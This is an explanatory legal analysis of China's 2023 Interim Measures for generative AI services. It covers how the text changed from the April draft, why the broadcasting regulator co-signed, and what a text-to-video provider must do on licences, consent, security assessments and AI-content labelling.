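# China's broadcasting regulator and the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services

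## From the April draft to the July 2023 measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) are China's first binding rules specifically for services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content. Since 15 August 2023 they have applied to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Seven central authorities issued them jointly, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and led the drafting, and the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which regulates broadcasting and online audiovisual programmes.

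The CAC is both a state agency and an organ of the Communist Party. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang traces its authority to a Party commission on cybersecurity chaired by President Xi Jinping, and its origins to the Party's propaganda department. Before it turned to generative AI, the CAC led two sets of rules on algorithms, one in 2021 on recommendation systems and one in 2022 on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes information control as a central goal of both sets of rules and of the CAC's first draft on generative AI.

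The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, a fairly low rank of Chinese law. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws passed by the national legislature rank above the administrative regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet), and both rank above the rules that ministries and agencies make. The Ministry of Justice checks the lower tiers against the higher ones. It examined 181 departmental rules in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China examines over 3,000 regulations in 2023 to consolidate legal framework* (2024). The Interim Measures can therefore add detail to a statute such as the Cybersecurity Law but cannot exempt anyone from it, which limits the effect of some of the deletions described below.

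### Dates and issuers

On 11 April 2023 the CAC, acting alone, published a draft (the April draft) and invited comments until 10 May. A CAC office meeting adopted the measures on 23 May, and the heads of the seven authorities signed the order on 10 July. The CAC put the measures online on 13 July; its web page, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is time-stamped 15:00. Commentators date the measures to either 10 or 13 July, but they mean the same text. The rules took effect on 15 August.

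| Issuer | Field | Head who signed |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, data, cybersecurity | Zhuang Rongwen |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Zheng Shanjie |
| Ministry of Education | Schools and universities | Huai Jinpeng |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Wang Zhigang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry and telecommunications | Jin Zhuanglong |
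| Ministry of Public Security | Police | Wang Xiaohong |
| NRTA | Broadcasting and online audiovisual programmes | Cao Shumin |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the seven authorities that issued the measures. According to the preamble of *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC meeting "deliberated and adopted" (审议通过) the measures, and the other six authorities "agreed" (同意) to them. The six are therefore co-issuers, authorities whose heads sign a rule jointly with the lead department, and the text is formally the CAC's own. The preamble does not give the dates of the six agreements or indicate which authority asked for which clause.

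### What the CAC changed

The April draft had 21 articles and the final text has 24. The law firm Han Kun (2023) marks every insertion and deletion in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, and Cai (2023) sets matching articles side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. The table below gives the main differences. "Provider" means an organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface.

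| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Art. 2: using the technology to serve that public; no coverage of research or in-house use |
| Output | Art. 4: must be true and accurate | Art. 4: effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Art. 7: provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: effective measures to improve all four |
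| Users' identity | Art. 9: real-name duty | No clause |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Art. 10: precautions for all users | Art. 10: precautions for minors |
| Profiling of users | Art. 11: ban | No clause |
| Bad output | Art. 15: filtering, and retraining within three months | Art. 14: prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Art. 6: every service to the public | Art. 17: services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
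| Labels on images and video | Art. 16 | Art. 12 |
| Film and television exception | None | Art. 2, second paragraph |
| Licences | None | Art. 23 |
| Penalties where higher law has none | Art. 20: up to termination of service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: up to suspension of service, with no fine |

In July the CAC changed the scope of the rules by striking the word "develop" from the first paragraph of Article 2 and adding a third paragraph. The new paragraph excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The words "to the public" were already in the Chinese text of the April draft, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls them an important addition. A reader of the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues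 (2023), in *Translation*, could miss this because it splits the sentence in two, so that research and development seem to fall under the rules even without a service to the public.

In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), three lawyers at Han Kun, see two practical benefits. Developers face a much lighter compliance burden before launch, and companies can use a model in their own office work with fewer worries. But Articles 7 and 8 still regulate how a provider gathers and annotates its training data, so a company that plans a public launch has to consider them early in development.

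The rule on accuracy changed the most in substance. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, and no developer in 2023 could have promised that a model wouldn't. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, points out that a strict reading of the draft would have allowed no hallucination from the day of launch. The final Article 4 requires effective measures suited to the type of service. The ban on false content also narrowed. The draft had prohibited "false information" outright, along with anything that might disturb the economic or social order. The final text prohibits false and harmful information within a list of content that laws and administrative regulations already forbid.

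Some of the deletions matter less than they appear to. The draft's real-name duty referred to the Cybersecurity Law, which still obliges network operators to ask users for their identity. Kawashima therefore does not regard the deletion as a large change, though he cites another commentary that finds the position unclear. The deleted fine was also limited. It would have applied only where no law or administrative regulation supplied a penalty, and only to providers who refused to correct a violation or whose violation was serious. Fines under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law remain available, because under Article 21 the authorities apply those statutes first.

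The removal of the three-month deadline was a more solid gain for providers. Under the draft, a provider that learned of output that broke the rules would have had to filter it and, within three months, prevent it from recurring through retraining or similar methods. Retraining a large model is expensive, and according to The China Project, the deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers. Article 14 of the final measures still lists retraining as one method of correction, but without a deadline. The final measures also added restrictions that were not in the draft. Article 14 requires providers to report any illegal content they find, and any users engaged in illegal activity, to the authorities. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

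The draft required every generative AI service to undergo a security assessment, a review of its risks under rules dating from 2018, and to register its algorithm with the CAC (algorithm filing) before launching to the public. Kawashima treats the final Article 17 as a continuation of the security assessment requirement, while Zhang reads it as a real narrowing that spares smaller companies in particular. The wording supports Zhang's reading, since the final article adds a qualifier about swaying opinion or mobilising people. How much relief this brings depends on how broadly the CAC interprets the qualifier.

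### Audio and video

Both the April draft and the July measures require providers to label generated images and video in accordance with the deep synthesis rules of 2022. Cai's table, which puts the two versions side by side, shows that the clause moved from Article 16 to Article 12 with only a slight change of word order. Han Kun's mark-up can mislead here because it compares articles by number, so it shows one labelling clause deleted from Article 16 and another added to Article 12.

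The final Measures made three main additions for audiovisual services. The second paragraph of Article 2 (the film and television exception) provides that where the state has other rules on using generative AI services for news publishing, film and television production, or artistic creation, those rules apply. Article 23 requires providers to obtain a licence wherever a law or administrative regulation requires one for a generative AI service. It does not create a licence itself, and it does not mention departmental rules, which rank below laws and administrative regulations. Article 16 names the broadcasting authorities among the bodies that supervise generative AI, whereas the draft mentioned only the CAC and "relevant" departments.

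Anyone who commented on the April draft therefore had no chance to comment on the clauses that concern film and television most directly.

### Why the text became milder

Officials have said little about why the draft changed. In the questions and answers on the measures, reproduced in the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they describe the final provisions and their purposes but do not discuss the draft. Outside observers have therefore relied on the two texts, the dates and a few public remarks, and have arrived at three overlapping explanations.

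One explanation for the changes is that the CAC listened to the public. Duan and colleagues write that the final text widely absorbed public feedback, and they credit that feedback with the exclusion of research and in-house use. Their firm had published criticisms and suggestions after the draft appeared, so they knew first-hand what lawyers were asking for. The CAC did hold a comment period, and the changes address complaints that people made at the time. But thirteen days is a short time to digest comments and rewrite most of a regulation. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the comment period "fast-tracked" and the draft a "makeshift effort". If so, much of the revision may have been routine fixes to a hastily written text. Kawashima disagrees that the draft was hasty, and sees signs of long preparation in its provisions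 on pre-training, fine-tuning and data annotation.

The second explanation is industry influence. The China Project thinks the lighter burden "likely" came from consultation with companies. The best evidence is a conference at Renmin University about two weeks after the draft appeared, which Kawashima describes. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, argued there that requiring accurate content conflicts with how generative AI works, and that early regulation should concentrate on illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, made a similar objection to blanket demands for truthful training data and output. Both got much of what they wanted in the final text. Articles 4 and 7 no longer demand guarantees, and Article 14 deals with illegal content and illegal use. The changes closely match the objections, but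 this doesn't show that the objections caused them. Cheng's objection was also not purely an industry view, since the academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which later co-issued the measures.

Zhang and Kawashima both favour some form of the third explanation, a bargain inside the government. Zhang describes the final text as an apparent compromise after intense negotiations, in which the planning commission and the science and industry ministries counterbalanced the CAC. Several additions fit this account. Article 1 now cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees. Articles 5 and 6 promote new applications, shared computing power and public training data, which a content regulator would have had little reason to cover at length.

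The list of signatories is weaker evidence than it may seem. The planning commission and the science ministry appear above the industry and police ministries because the State Council customarily lists its departments in that order, although The China Project treats the order as significant. The industry and police ministries had already co-issued both of the CAC's earlier algorithm rules, so their names alone cannot explain a change of tone. That argument depends on the planning commission and the science ministry, which were new signatories.

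On 28 April, between the draft and its adoption, the Politburo (the Party's leading policy body) called for attention to the development of general AI, for an "innovation ecosystem" and for attention to risk, in that order. Kawashima thinks it highly likely that the leaders had the draft in mind. The official questions and answers cite the same sentence as the first reason for making the measures. Zhang adds that the economy was in a slump, business confidence was low after the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology companies, and youth unemployment was above 20 per cent by June 2023. Such pressure would have strengthened the ministries that wanted growth, but it could equally have persuaded the CAC to retreat with little resistance.

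Kawashima assumes that the text of 23 May is the one published in July, which would mean that the whole reversal took six weeks. That is the natural reading of the preamble. But the seven agency heads did not sign until 48 days later, and the order contains only the final version, so the text may have been edited in between. On balance, the deleted duties look like a response to critics in industry and the legal profession, and the new promotional clauses look like the work of the ministries that promote technology. The evidence for the first explanation is somewhat stronger, because only the critics spoke in public.

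None of these accounts explains why the NRTA was one of the issuers. It is not a ministry responsible for industrial growth, and neither Zhang nor Kawashima gives it any role in softening the draft beyond co-issuing the measures.

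## Why the broadcasting regulator signed

The CAC's official Q&A on the Interim Measures does not explain why any signatory was chosen, and the order issuing the measures records only that the NRTA agreed. Any account of why the NRTA signed is therefore an inference. The evidence comes from the law on rule-making, research on how the CAC works, and the AI rules that the NRTA has and has not signed.

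### The law on joint rules

Under Article 92 of the Legislation Law, when a matter falls within the powers of two or more State Council departments, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or make a rule jointly. Article 9 of the State Council's *规章制定程序条例* (2017), its regulation on how departments make rules, says that a rule one department makes alone in these circumstances is invalid. Companies and citizens who think a rule conflicts with higher law may write to the State Council to ask for a review, and the State Council can amend or annul the rule.

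The NRTA's responsibility for online audiovisual programmes overlaps with the Interim Measures, which cover generated audio and video. Under Article 24 of the 2022 deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, a deep synthesis company that runs an online audiovisual programme service must also follow the broadcasting authorities' rules. The overlap is partial because a text chatbot is not a programme service, and a tool that makes a short clip for one user is not clearly one either. But the film and television exception concerns television production, which is clearly within the NRTA's remit.

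However, overlap alone cannot trigger the duty to sign. The deep synthesis rules apply to voice cloning, face swapping and generated video, and the NRTA did not sign them. If every shared subject required a joint rule, the deep synthesis rules would be invalid, but the government treats them as valid. Article 12 of the Interim Measures relies on them for its labelling duty, and the NRTA itself later co-issued labelling rules that cite them as a legal basis.

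The State Council's regulation has a lighter procedure for looser overlaps. Under Article 17, a department must fully consult another department if its draft concerns that department's duties or is closely related to them. The regulation has no test for when consultation is not enough. If departments disagree about who holds which powers, the drafting department's legal office must mediate, and any dispute it cannot settle goes to the drafting department's leaders. Unsettled disputes over a CAC draft therefore go to the CAC's own leaders, which gives the CAC considerable say over which departments it must bring in.

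### What the NRTA signed and did not sign

The NRTA helped regulate deepfakes as early as 2019, when it joined the CAC and the Ministry of Culture and Tourism in issuing rules on online audio and video services. In its Q&A on the rules, *《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), the CAC put the number of online video users at 759 million and said deepfakes concentrated and amplified existing risks. The rules required providers to label synthetic audio and video conspicuously, deploy tools to detect it, and carry out a security assessment before launching certain services based on new technology.

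In September 2021 the NRTA was one of nine bodies that issued a guidance document on the governance of algorithms, which Sheehan (2023) lists in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. It did not sign the binding rules on recommendation algorithms three months later, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), which govern the systems that choose what a user sees next in a feed. Nor did it sign the deep synthesis rules in November 2022. It then signed the Interim Measures and, in March 2025, the labelling rules, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*.

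The NRTA is not among the five agencies that issued the April 2026 rules on human-like AI, though the rules expressly cover emotional interaction through audio and video. Human-like AI here means services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the issuers are the CAC, the planning commission, the industry and police ministries, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer protection.

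The table shows who issued each binding text and which authorities the text names as supervisors. It omits the CAC, which is both an issuer and a named supervisor in every case. The telecommunications authority is the industry ministry.

| Rules | Issued with the CAC by | Named as supervisors | NRTA signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online audio and video, 2019 | Culture ministry, NRTA | Culture, broadcasting | Yes |
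| Recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Industry and police ministries, market regulator | Telecommunications, police, market regulation | No |
| Deep synthesis, 2022 | Industry and police ministries | Telecommunications, police | No |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Planning commission; education, science, industry and police ministries; NRTA | The same six fields, plus press and publication | Yes |
| AI labelling, 2025 | Industry and police ministries, NRTA | Telecommunications, police, broadcasting | Yes |
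| Human-like AI, 2026 | Planning commission, industry and police ministries, market regulator | The same four fields, plus press and publication | No |

The two lists match almost perfectly. The NRTA signed every text that gave broadcasting authorities a supervisory role, and no others. The only mismatch concerns the press and publication authorities, which had a role in 2023 and again in 2026 but signed neither time. The evidence is limited, because there are only six cases and several of the lists of supervisors end with "and other departments". The same officials also presumably settled both lists together, so the match only partly explains why the NRTA signed. It leaves open why the CAC gave broadcasting authorities a role in 2023 when it had not done so in 2022.

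The NRTA most likely signed the Interim Measures because they rely on sector regulators to make rules for particular industries. Under the second paragraph of Article 16, the national authorities are to write graded rules or guidelines for the use of generative AI in the sectors concerned. The film and television exception also implies that a body other than the CAC makes rules on production. The deep synthesis rules, by contrast, regulate a technique, and in Article 24 the CAC left programme services to the broadcasting authorities' existing rules. The education ministry, which had signed neither of the CAC's earlier binding rules on algorithms, joined at the same time as the NRTA.

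The human-like AI rules, by contrast, deal mainly with emotional dependence, users in crisis and the protection of minors. Article 31 requires providers whose services extend into health care or finance to follow those sectors' rules as well, but no equivalent clause covers programmes.

Under this narrower version of the legal explanation, an agency must sign a rule that gives it work to do, but need not sign one merely because the rule covers video. This explains the NRTA's three absences, but it does not account for the press and publication authorities and cannot fully explain the NRTA's signatures. The NRTA also signed the 2021 opinions, which were guidance, and the 2025 labelling rules, which were issued under a notice without the numbered order that Article 30 of the State Council's regulation prescribes for a departmental rule. The threat of invalidity under Article 9 did not apply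 to the opinions, and it is doubtful that it applied to the labelling rules. Of the four texts in the table that the CAC issued as numbered orders (Nos. 9, 12, 15 and 21), the NRTA signed only No. 15, the Interim Measures.

### Support and enforcement

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, gives a more political explanation. He writes that the CAC puts its concerns on the Party leadership's agenda and writes the draft, often with help from experts at think tanks attached to other ministries. It adds those ministries as co-signatories only when the text becomes final, which he describes as "creating bureaucratic buy-in and enhancing enforcement capabilities". Sheehan published this three days before the CAC released the Interim Measures. He was generalising from the earlier rules and does not discuss the NRTA's part in them.

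The Interim Measures are therefore a fair test of his account, which fits the timing well. Sheehan (2024) records in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the CAC issued the drafts of the recommendation and deep synthesis rules alone; other authorities appeared only on the final versions. The same happened with the Interim Measures in 2023 and again with the human-like AI rules. The CAC released the draft of those rules in its own name in a notice of 27 December 2025, and the four co-issuers joined for the final text in April.

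The best evidence on enforcement comes from the 2025 labelling rules. Their covering notice instructs the broadcasting bureaus of every province, along with the local internet offices, communications administrations and police, to carry out the rules. Because the NRTA signed, a text led by the CAC could be sent as an instruction to offices that answer to a different agency. The July 2023 order contains no such instruction, but the Interim Measures leave inspections and penalties to "relevant" authorities, and the CAC had an obvious interest in having the broadcasting bureaus among them.

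Sheehan's account is weaker at explaining the CAC's choice of partners. Broadcasting bureaus would have been just as useful against deepfakes in 2022, when the CAC did without them. Explaining their absence requires the added assumption that the CAC recruits only the agencies whose work the final text calls for. With that assumption, the account predicts the same signatories as the law on joint rules. The two explanations are compatible, since the CAC could have needed the NRTA's signature by law and also welcomed it for the reasons Sheehan gives.

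### Did the NRTA want a say?

The China Project suggests that the CAC brought in bodies "who want a seat at AI regulation". It gives the industry and police ministries as examples and also discusses the planning commission and the science ministry, but it never mentions the NRTA. The general idea is plausible, since Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as fiercely competitive, and the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI more attractive to regulate.

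The NRTA's record fits this explanation poorly. By the end of 2021 it had co-issued rules that addressed deepfakes and signed the opinions on algorithms, so it had good reason to want a place in the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, but it appears in neither. The NRTA may have asked for a place and been refused by the CAC, then succeeded in 2023. The published documents don't rule this out, but an explanation that fits both outcomes so easily does not help much in predicting either. Two signatures in a row also did not lead to a third in 2026.

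A variant of the idea is that the planning commission brought more agencies into the 2023 measures. This is plausible because, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the top leadership gave the commission the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, without announcing it. But the commission also signed the human-like AI rules, and the NRTA did not, so the commission's involvement does not by itself explain why the NRTA signed the 2023 measures.

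On this record the narrow legal explanation is the strongest of the three, though the press and publication authorities are a real difficulty for it. The CAC's rules on digital virtual humans may provide a further test. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by four lawyers at Han Kun (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the rules were out for comment in April 2026. If the final text gives broadcasting authorities a role and the NRTA does not sign, the legal explanation will look considerably weaker. If the NRTA signs without any such role, that would be better evidence that it wants a say for its own sake.

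### What the signature does in law

Signing did not give the NRTA a new field to regulate. Article 16 of the Interim Measures directs the authorities it lists to strengthen their management of generative AI services "according to their respective duties" (依据各自职责). It lists broadcasting authorities and press and publication authorities on the same terms, although only the broadcasting authorities had a signatory. Including the press and publication authorities would be pointless if authority under the measures came from signing.

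Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law and Article 3 of the State Council's regulation, a department may not use a rule to add to its own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The seven authorities therefore could not have enlarged the NRTA's remit by agreement among themselves.

The measures give authorities some tools to use within their existing remits. Under Article 19, the relevant authorities may inspect a service, and the provider must explain on request the source, amount and types of its training data, how workers annotated it, and how the algorithm works. A broadcasting authority can use these powers, and the fallback penalties in Article 21, on a service that already falls within its duties. A press authority can do the same, even though it did not sign the measures. The NRTA head's signature on the order does not give the NRTA authority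 over a company that offers only a text chatbot.

In practice the boundary may be less firm. The legal scholar Zheng Xiaojun argues in *跨部门协同的法治界限* (2025), an article on the legal limits of cooperation between departments, that agencies which share resources, services or technology may also pass statutory powers to bodies never authorised to hold them. He thinks a department should handle alone whatever its own expertise covers, and call on others only when a problem needs functions it lacks. Zheng is writing about cooperation in general, not the NRTA, but his concern would apply if, say, a broadcasting bureau used its power over a video platform to enforce the CAC's requirements on training data.

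Signing should give the NRTA a part in interpreting the Interim Measures. Under Article 33 of the State Council's regulation, whoever makes a rule has the power to interpret it, and an official interpretation has the same force as the rule. Article 30 describes the people who sign a joint rule as the heads of the departments that made it jointly. This suggests that the NRTA is one of the makers, even though the order credits the CAC with adopting the Measures and the other six departments only with agreeing. The recommendation algorithm rules support this reading, because their order uses the same formula and their Article 34 assigns interpretation to the CAC together with the three authorities that agreed. The Interim Measures have no clause on interpretation, so the general rule in Article 33 should apply.

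The procedure for making a rule also applies to amending or repealing it. As long as the measures give broadcasting authorities a role, the CAC would probably need the NRTA's signature again to change them. It would have to consult the press and publication authorities on changes that affect their duties but, based on what happened in 2023, could proceed without their signature.

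## What a service that generates images, audio or video must do

A company that launches a text-to-video app in China must comply with the Interim Measures and several other sets of rules. The most demanding are the deep synthesis rules of 2022, which cover generated faces, voices, music and images, and so nearly everything such an app produces. They are stricter than the Interim Measures in several places, so some of the relief the CAC granted in July 2023 did not benefit video companies.

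### Scope and licences

The Interim Measures apply if the company offers the app to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Under Article 22, the company is a provider even if it uses another firm's model through a programming interface. In one such case, which the CAC published on 15 September 2026, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models, and the local cyberspace office warned it for skipping the security assessment. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) concludes that a company cannot leave compliance to the firm whose model it uses, though not every product built on an interface will need an assessment.

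It is less clear whether a developer that sells access only to other businesses is a provider. Article 22 includes services offered through an interface, but Article 2 requires that the service be offered to the public, and neither article defines "the public". The deep synthesis rules avoid this problem by placing separate duties on "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service.

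Under Article 23, a provider must hold any licence that laws and administrative regulations require for its service. An app that charges users will usually need a telecoms licence from the local communications administration under the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services.

The company may also need the NRTA's licence for online audiovisual services, depending on what happens to the finished clip. The licence comes from 2007 rules issued by the NRTA's predecessor and the information industry ministry. They cover anyone who makes, edits or compiles programmes and offers them to the public online, and anyone who runs a service on which others upload and spread programmes. An app that returns a clip only to the user who asked for it probably does neither. If the company adds a public feed where users post their clips, it is running an upload service and should expect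 to need the licence. The 2007 rules reserve the licence for state-owned or state-controlled companies, so a private start-up has a strong reason to let established platforms show the clips instead.

### Training data, faces and voices

Under Article 7, the provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. To use personal information, including footage of identifiable people, it needs consent or another ground that a law or administrative regulation recognises. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the Beijing Internet Court has held that the facial information used in face-swapping apps is protected personal information. If people annotate the data, Article 8 requires the provider to write clear instructions, check samples of their work and train them. The CAC is the main regulator for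 personal information, while copyright disputes usually go to court.

Article 4 bans generated content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, such as incitement to subversion, terrorist propaganda, pornography, and false and harmful information. The CAC and the police mainly enforce this ban. Article 4 also protects a person's likeness, reputation, honour and privacy, and people can enforce those rights themselves. Legal 500 reports that the Beijing Internet Court ruled against an AI companion app that used a person's name and likeness without permission, and that the Supreme People's Court has published a case in which voice cloning infringed a person's voice rights.

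Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so it cannot easily present itself as a neutral toolmaker. In a Changsha copyright case that Legal 500 describes, the court similarly held that being a technical service provider was not a sufficient defence for a platform that itself hosted infringing AI video clips.

Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers of tools that edit faces or voices to prompt users to tell the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The wording leaves a gap because Article 14 mentions only editing, while Article 15, on security assessments, covers "generating or editing". A user who uploads an actor's photograph is much more clearly editing a face than one who types the actor's name, although the actor has the same rights under Article 4 of the Interim Measures in both cases.

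ByteDance faced this problem in February 2026, when lifelike clips of public figures made with its video model Seedance 2.0 spread online. The model's operators suspended the use of real images and videos as reference material on 10 February, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*. That removes the easiest way to copy a face, but a model may still be able to reproduce a famous face it learned in training.

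The CAC dropped the April draft's real-name duty, but Article 9 of the deep synthesis rules still requires providers to verify users' identities before offering them publishing services. Article 10 of those rules requires providers to review both user inputs and model outputs, by software or by hand. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids them to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user, so a provider needs a legal reason for each reference photograph it stores.

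### Assessment and filing

The CAC runs both the security assessment and the algorithm filing that Article 17 requires of services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. Its 2018 rules on assessments cover short video, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), among other services, which suggests that Article 17 applies broadly. The Jiangsu case also suggests this, since those websites only answered questions.

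A video company gains little from the narrower wording because Article 15 of the deep synthesis rules requires a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, regardless of its influence on public opinion. The company may carry out this assessment itself or hire a professional body to do it.

The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms give a company ten working days after launch to file, but Legal 500 describes filing as happening before launch. Filing before launch is safer, because Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check both the assessment and the filing. After filing, the company must display its filing number prominently in the app, with a link to the public record.

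### Labels

Article 12 refers providers to the deep synthesis rules for labelling. Article 16 of those rules requires the service to mark everything it generates or edits, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous notice when content such as a generated face, an imitated voice or a realistic scene might mislead the public.

The 2025 labelling rules, which the CAC and its three co-issuers enforce, turned these duties into detailed requirements and took effect on 1 September 2025. Under the rules, the conspicuous notice is an "explicit label" and the mark in the file's data is an "implicit label". The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard that took effect the same day, gives the measurements.

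| Explicit label | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Text | Speech or a rhythm | Text |
| Wording | "AI" or 人工智能, with 生成 (generated), 合成 (synthesised) or both | The same, if spoken | The same as for images |
| Position | Edge or corner | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Edge or corner, from the opening frame; repeats are optional |
| Minimum height of text | 5% of the shortest side | Not applicable | 5% of the shortest side |
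| Duration or pace | Not applicable | Normal speech, about 120 to 160 characters a minute | At least 2 seconds at normal speed |

The rhythm for audio is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". An annex to the standard lists text-to-video, image-to-video and music generation as typical services that need explicit labels if their output could mislead people. The annex is not binding, and a provider might argue that nobody would mistake an obvious cartoon for real footage. But the provider must still offer users a way to add a label, so labelling everything is simpler.

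Article 4 of the labelling rules requires a video to have a label on the opening frame "and" (和) in a suitable place around the player. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates 和 as "or", which would let a provider choose between them. The label around the player disappears when the user downloads the clip, but the same article requires every downloaded, copied or exported file to carry its own explicit label.

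The implicit label is a short text string in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture or sound. It records whether the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a unique number for the item. It also has fields for the platform that later distributes the file, and reserved fields where companies may store information for detecting changes to the data. The labelling rules encourage but do not require invisible watermarks in the picture or sound itself. In its official answers on the rules, the CAC explains that watermarking multimedia files is still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs.

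A user may ask for a picture without the explicit label, for example to edit it into a longer work. Article 9 lets the provider supply it if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The exemption covers only the explicit label, so the metadata must stay in the file.

### Duties of distribution platforms

A platform that publishes the clip must examine the file and put its own notice next to the clip. The wording of the notice depends on the evidence the platform finds, and the standard provides a matching metadata value.

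| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the clip as AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the uploader | The clip may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of generation | The clip is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each case the platform adds its name or code and an item number to the metadata. It must also give uploaders a labelling tool and remind them to declare AI content. China Daily reported in May 2026 that short-video platforms must also show whether a video is AI-generated, fictional or dramatised, marketing, reposted or personal opinion. For footage of real events, uploaders may choose "no label required", which viewers do not see.

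### One clip from prompt to upload

Suppose a user gives the app a photograph of a well-known actor and asks for a ten-second clip of the actor walking through a market. The clip is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high and runs at 30 frames a second.

1. Before generating anything, the app checks the user's identity, screens the prompt and the photograph, and tells the user to obtain the actor's separate consent. Without consent the user should not go ahead, because a label does not cure an infringement of the actor's likeness.
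2. The app places the words "AI生成" in a corner from the opening frame. The shortest side is 1,080 pixels, so the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. They must stay on screen for at least two seconds, which is 60 of the clip's 300 frames.
3. The app writes the value 1, its own name and a unique number into the metadata. At this stage the fields for the distributor repeat the provider's details.
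4. The user downloads the clip with both labels. If the user obtains a copy without the visible label on 1 October 2026, the provider must keep its record until at least 1 April 2027.
5. The user declares the clip as AI-generated when uploading it. The platform finds the value 1, tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated and fills in its own details as distributor.

If the user also exports the actor's cloned voice as a separate sound file, that file needs an audio label. The six characters 人工智能生成 ("AI-generated") take 2.25 to 3 seconds to say at the standard's normal pace.

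Ordinary editing can remove or shrink these labels. Cropping the clip to a square cuts 420 pixels from the top and 420 from the bottom, including any label in a bottom corner. Cutting the first two seconds also removes the label if the provider showed it only for the minimum time. If a user shrinks a 1,920 by 1,080 landscape clip to fit across a vertical frame 1,080 pixels wide, its 54-pixel label shrinks to about 30 pixels, or 2.8% of the new frame's shortest side.

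Software that re-saves a video may also discard the metadata. If the uploader doesn't disclose that the video is AI-generated, the platform must rely on its own detection, and if that fails, the video appears without a notice. An unnamed lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs expects the rules' success to depend partly on how well metadata and watermarks resist tampering and work across different systems. To help labels work across systems, China's national cybersecurity standards committee consulted until July 2025 on a draft guide to metadata labels for different video formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods*.

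The rules on removing labels are inconsistent. Article 10 of the labelling rules bans "malicious" removal and the supply of tools for it, which may not cover someone who crops a clip merely to fit a phone screen. Article 18 of the deep synthesis rules bans removal by technical means, without limiting the ban to malicious removal. Under either text, someone who innocently crops out a label and uploads the clip must still declare it as AI-generated.

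### Complaints, inspections and foreign services

Article 14 requires a provider to remove and report illegal content, to warn, restrict or cut off any user who is breaking the law, and to keep records. Article 11 of the deep synthesis rules also requires the provider to report false information and publish a correction.

Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain and to publish their complaint procedure and response time. It does not set a response time, so providers can choose their own. Under Article 18, users may also complain directly to the authorities. In June 2026 the CAC opened a public platform for complaints about AI, according to Legal 500.

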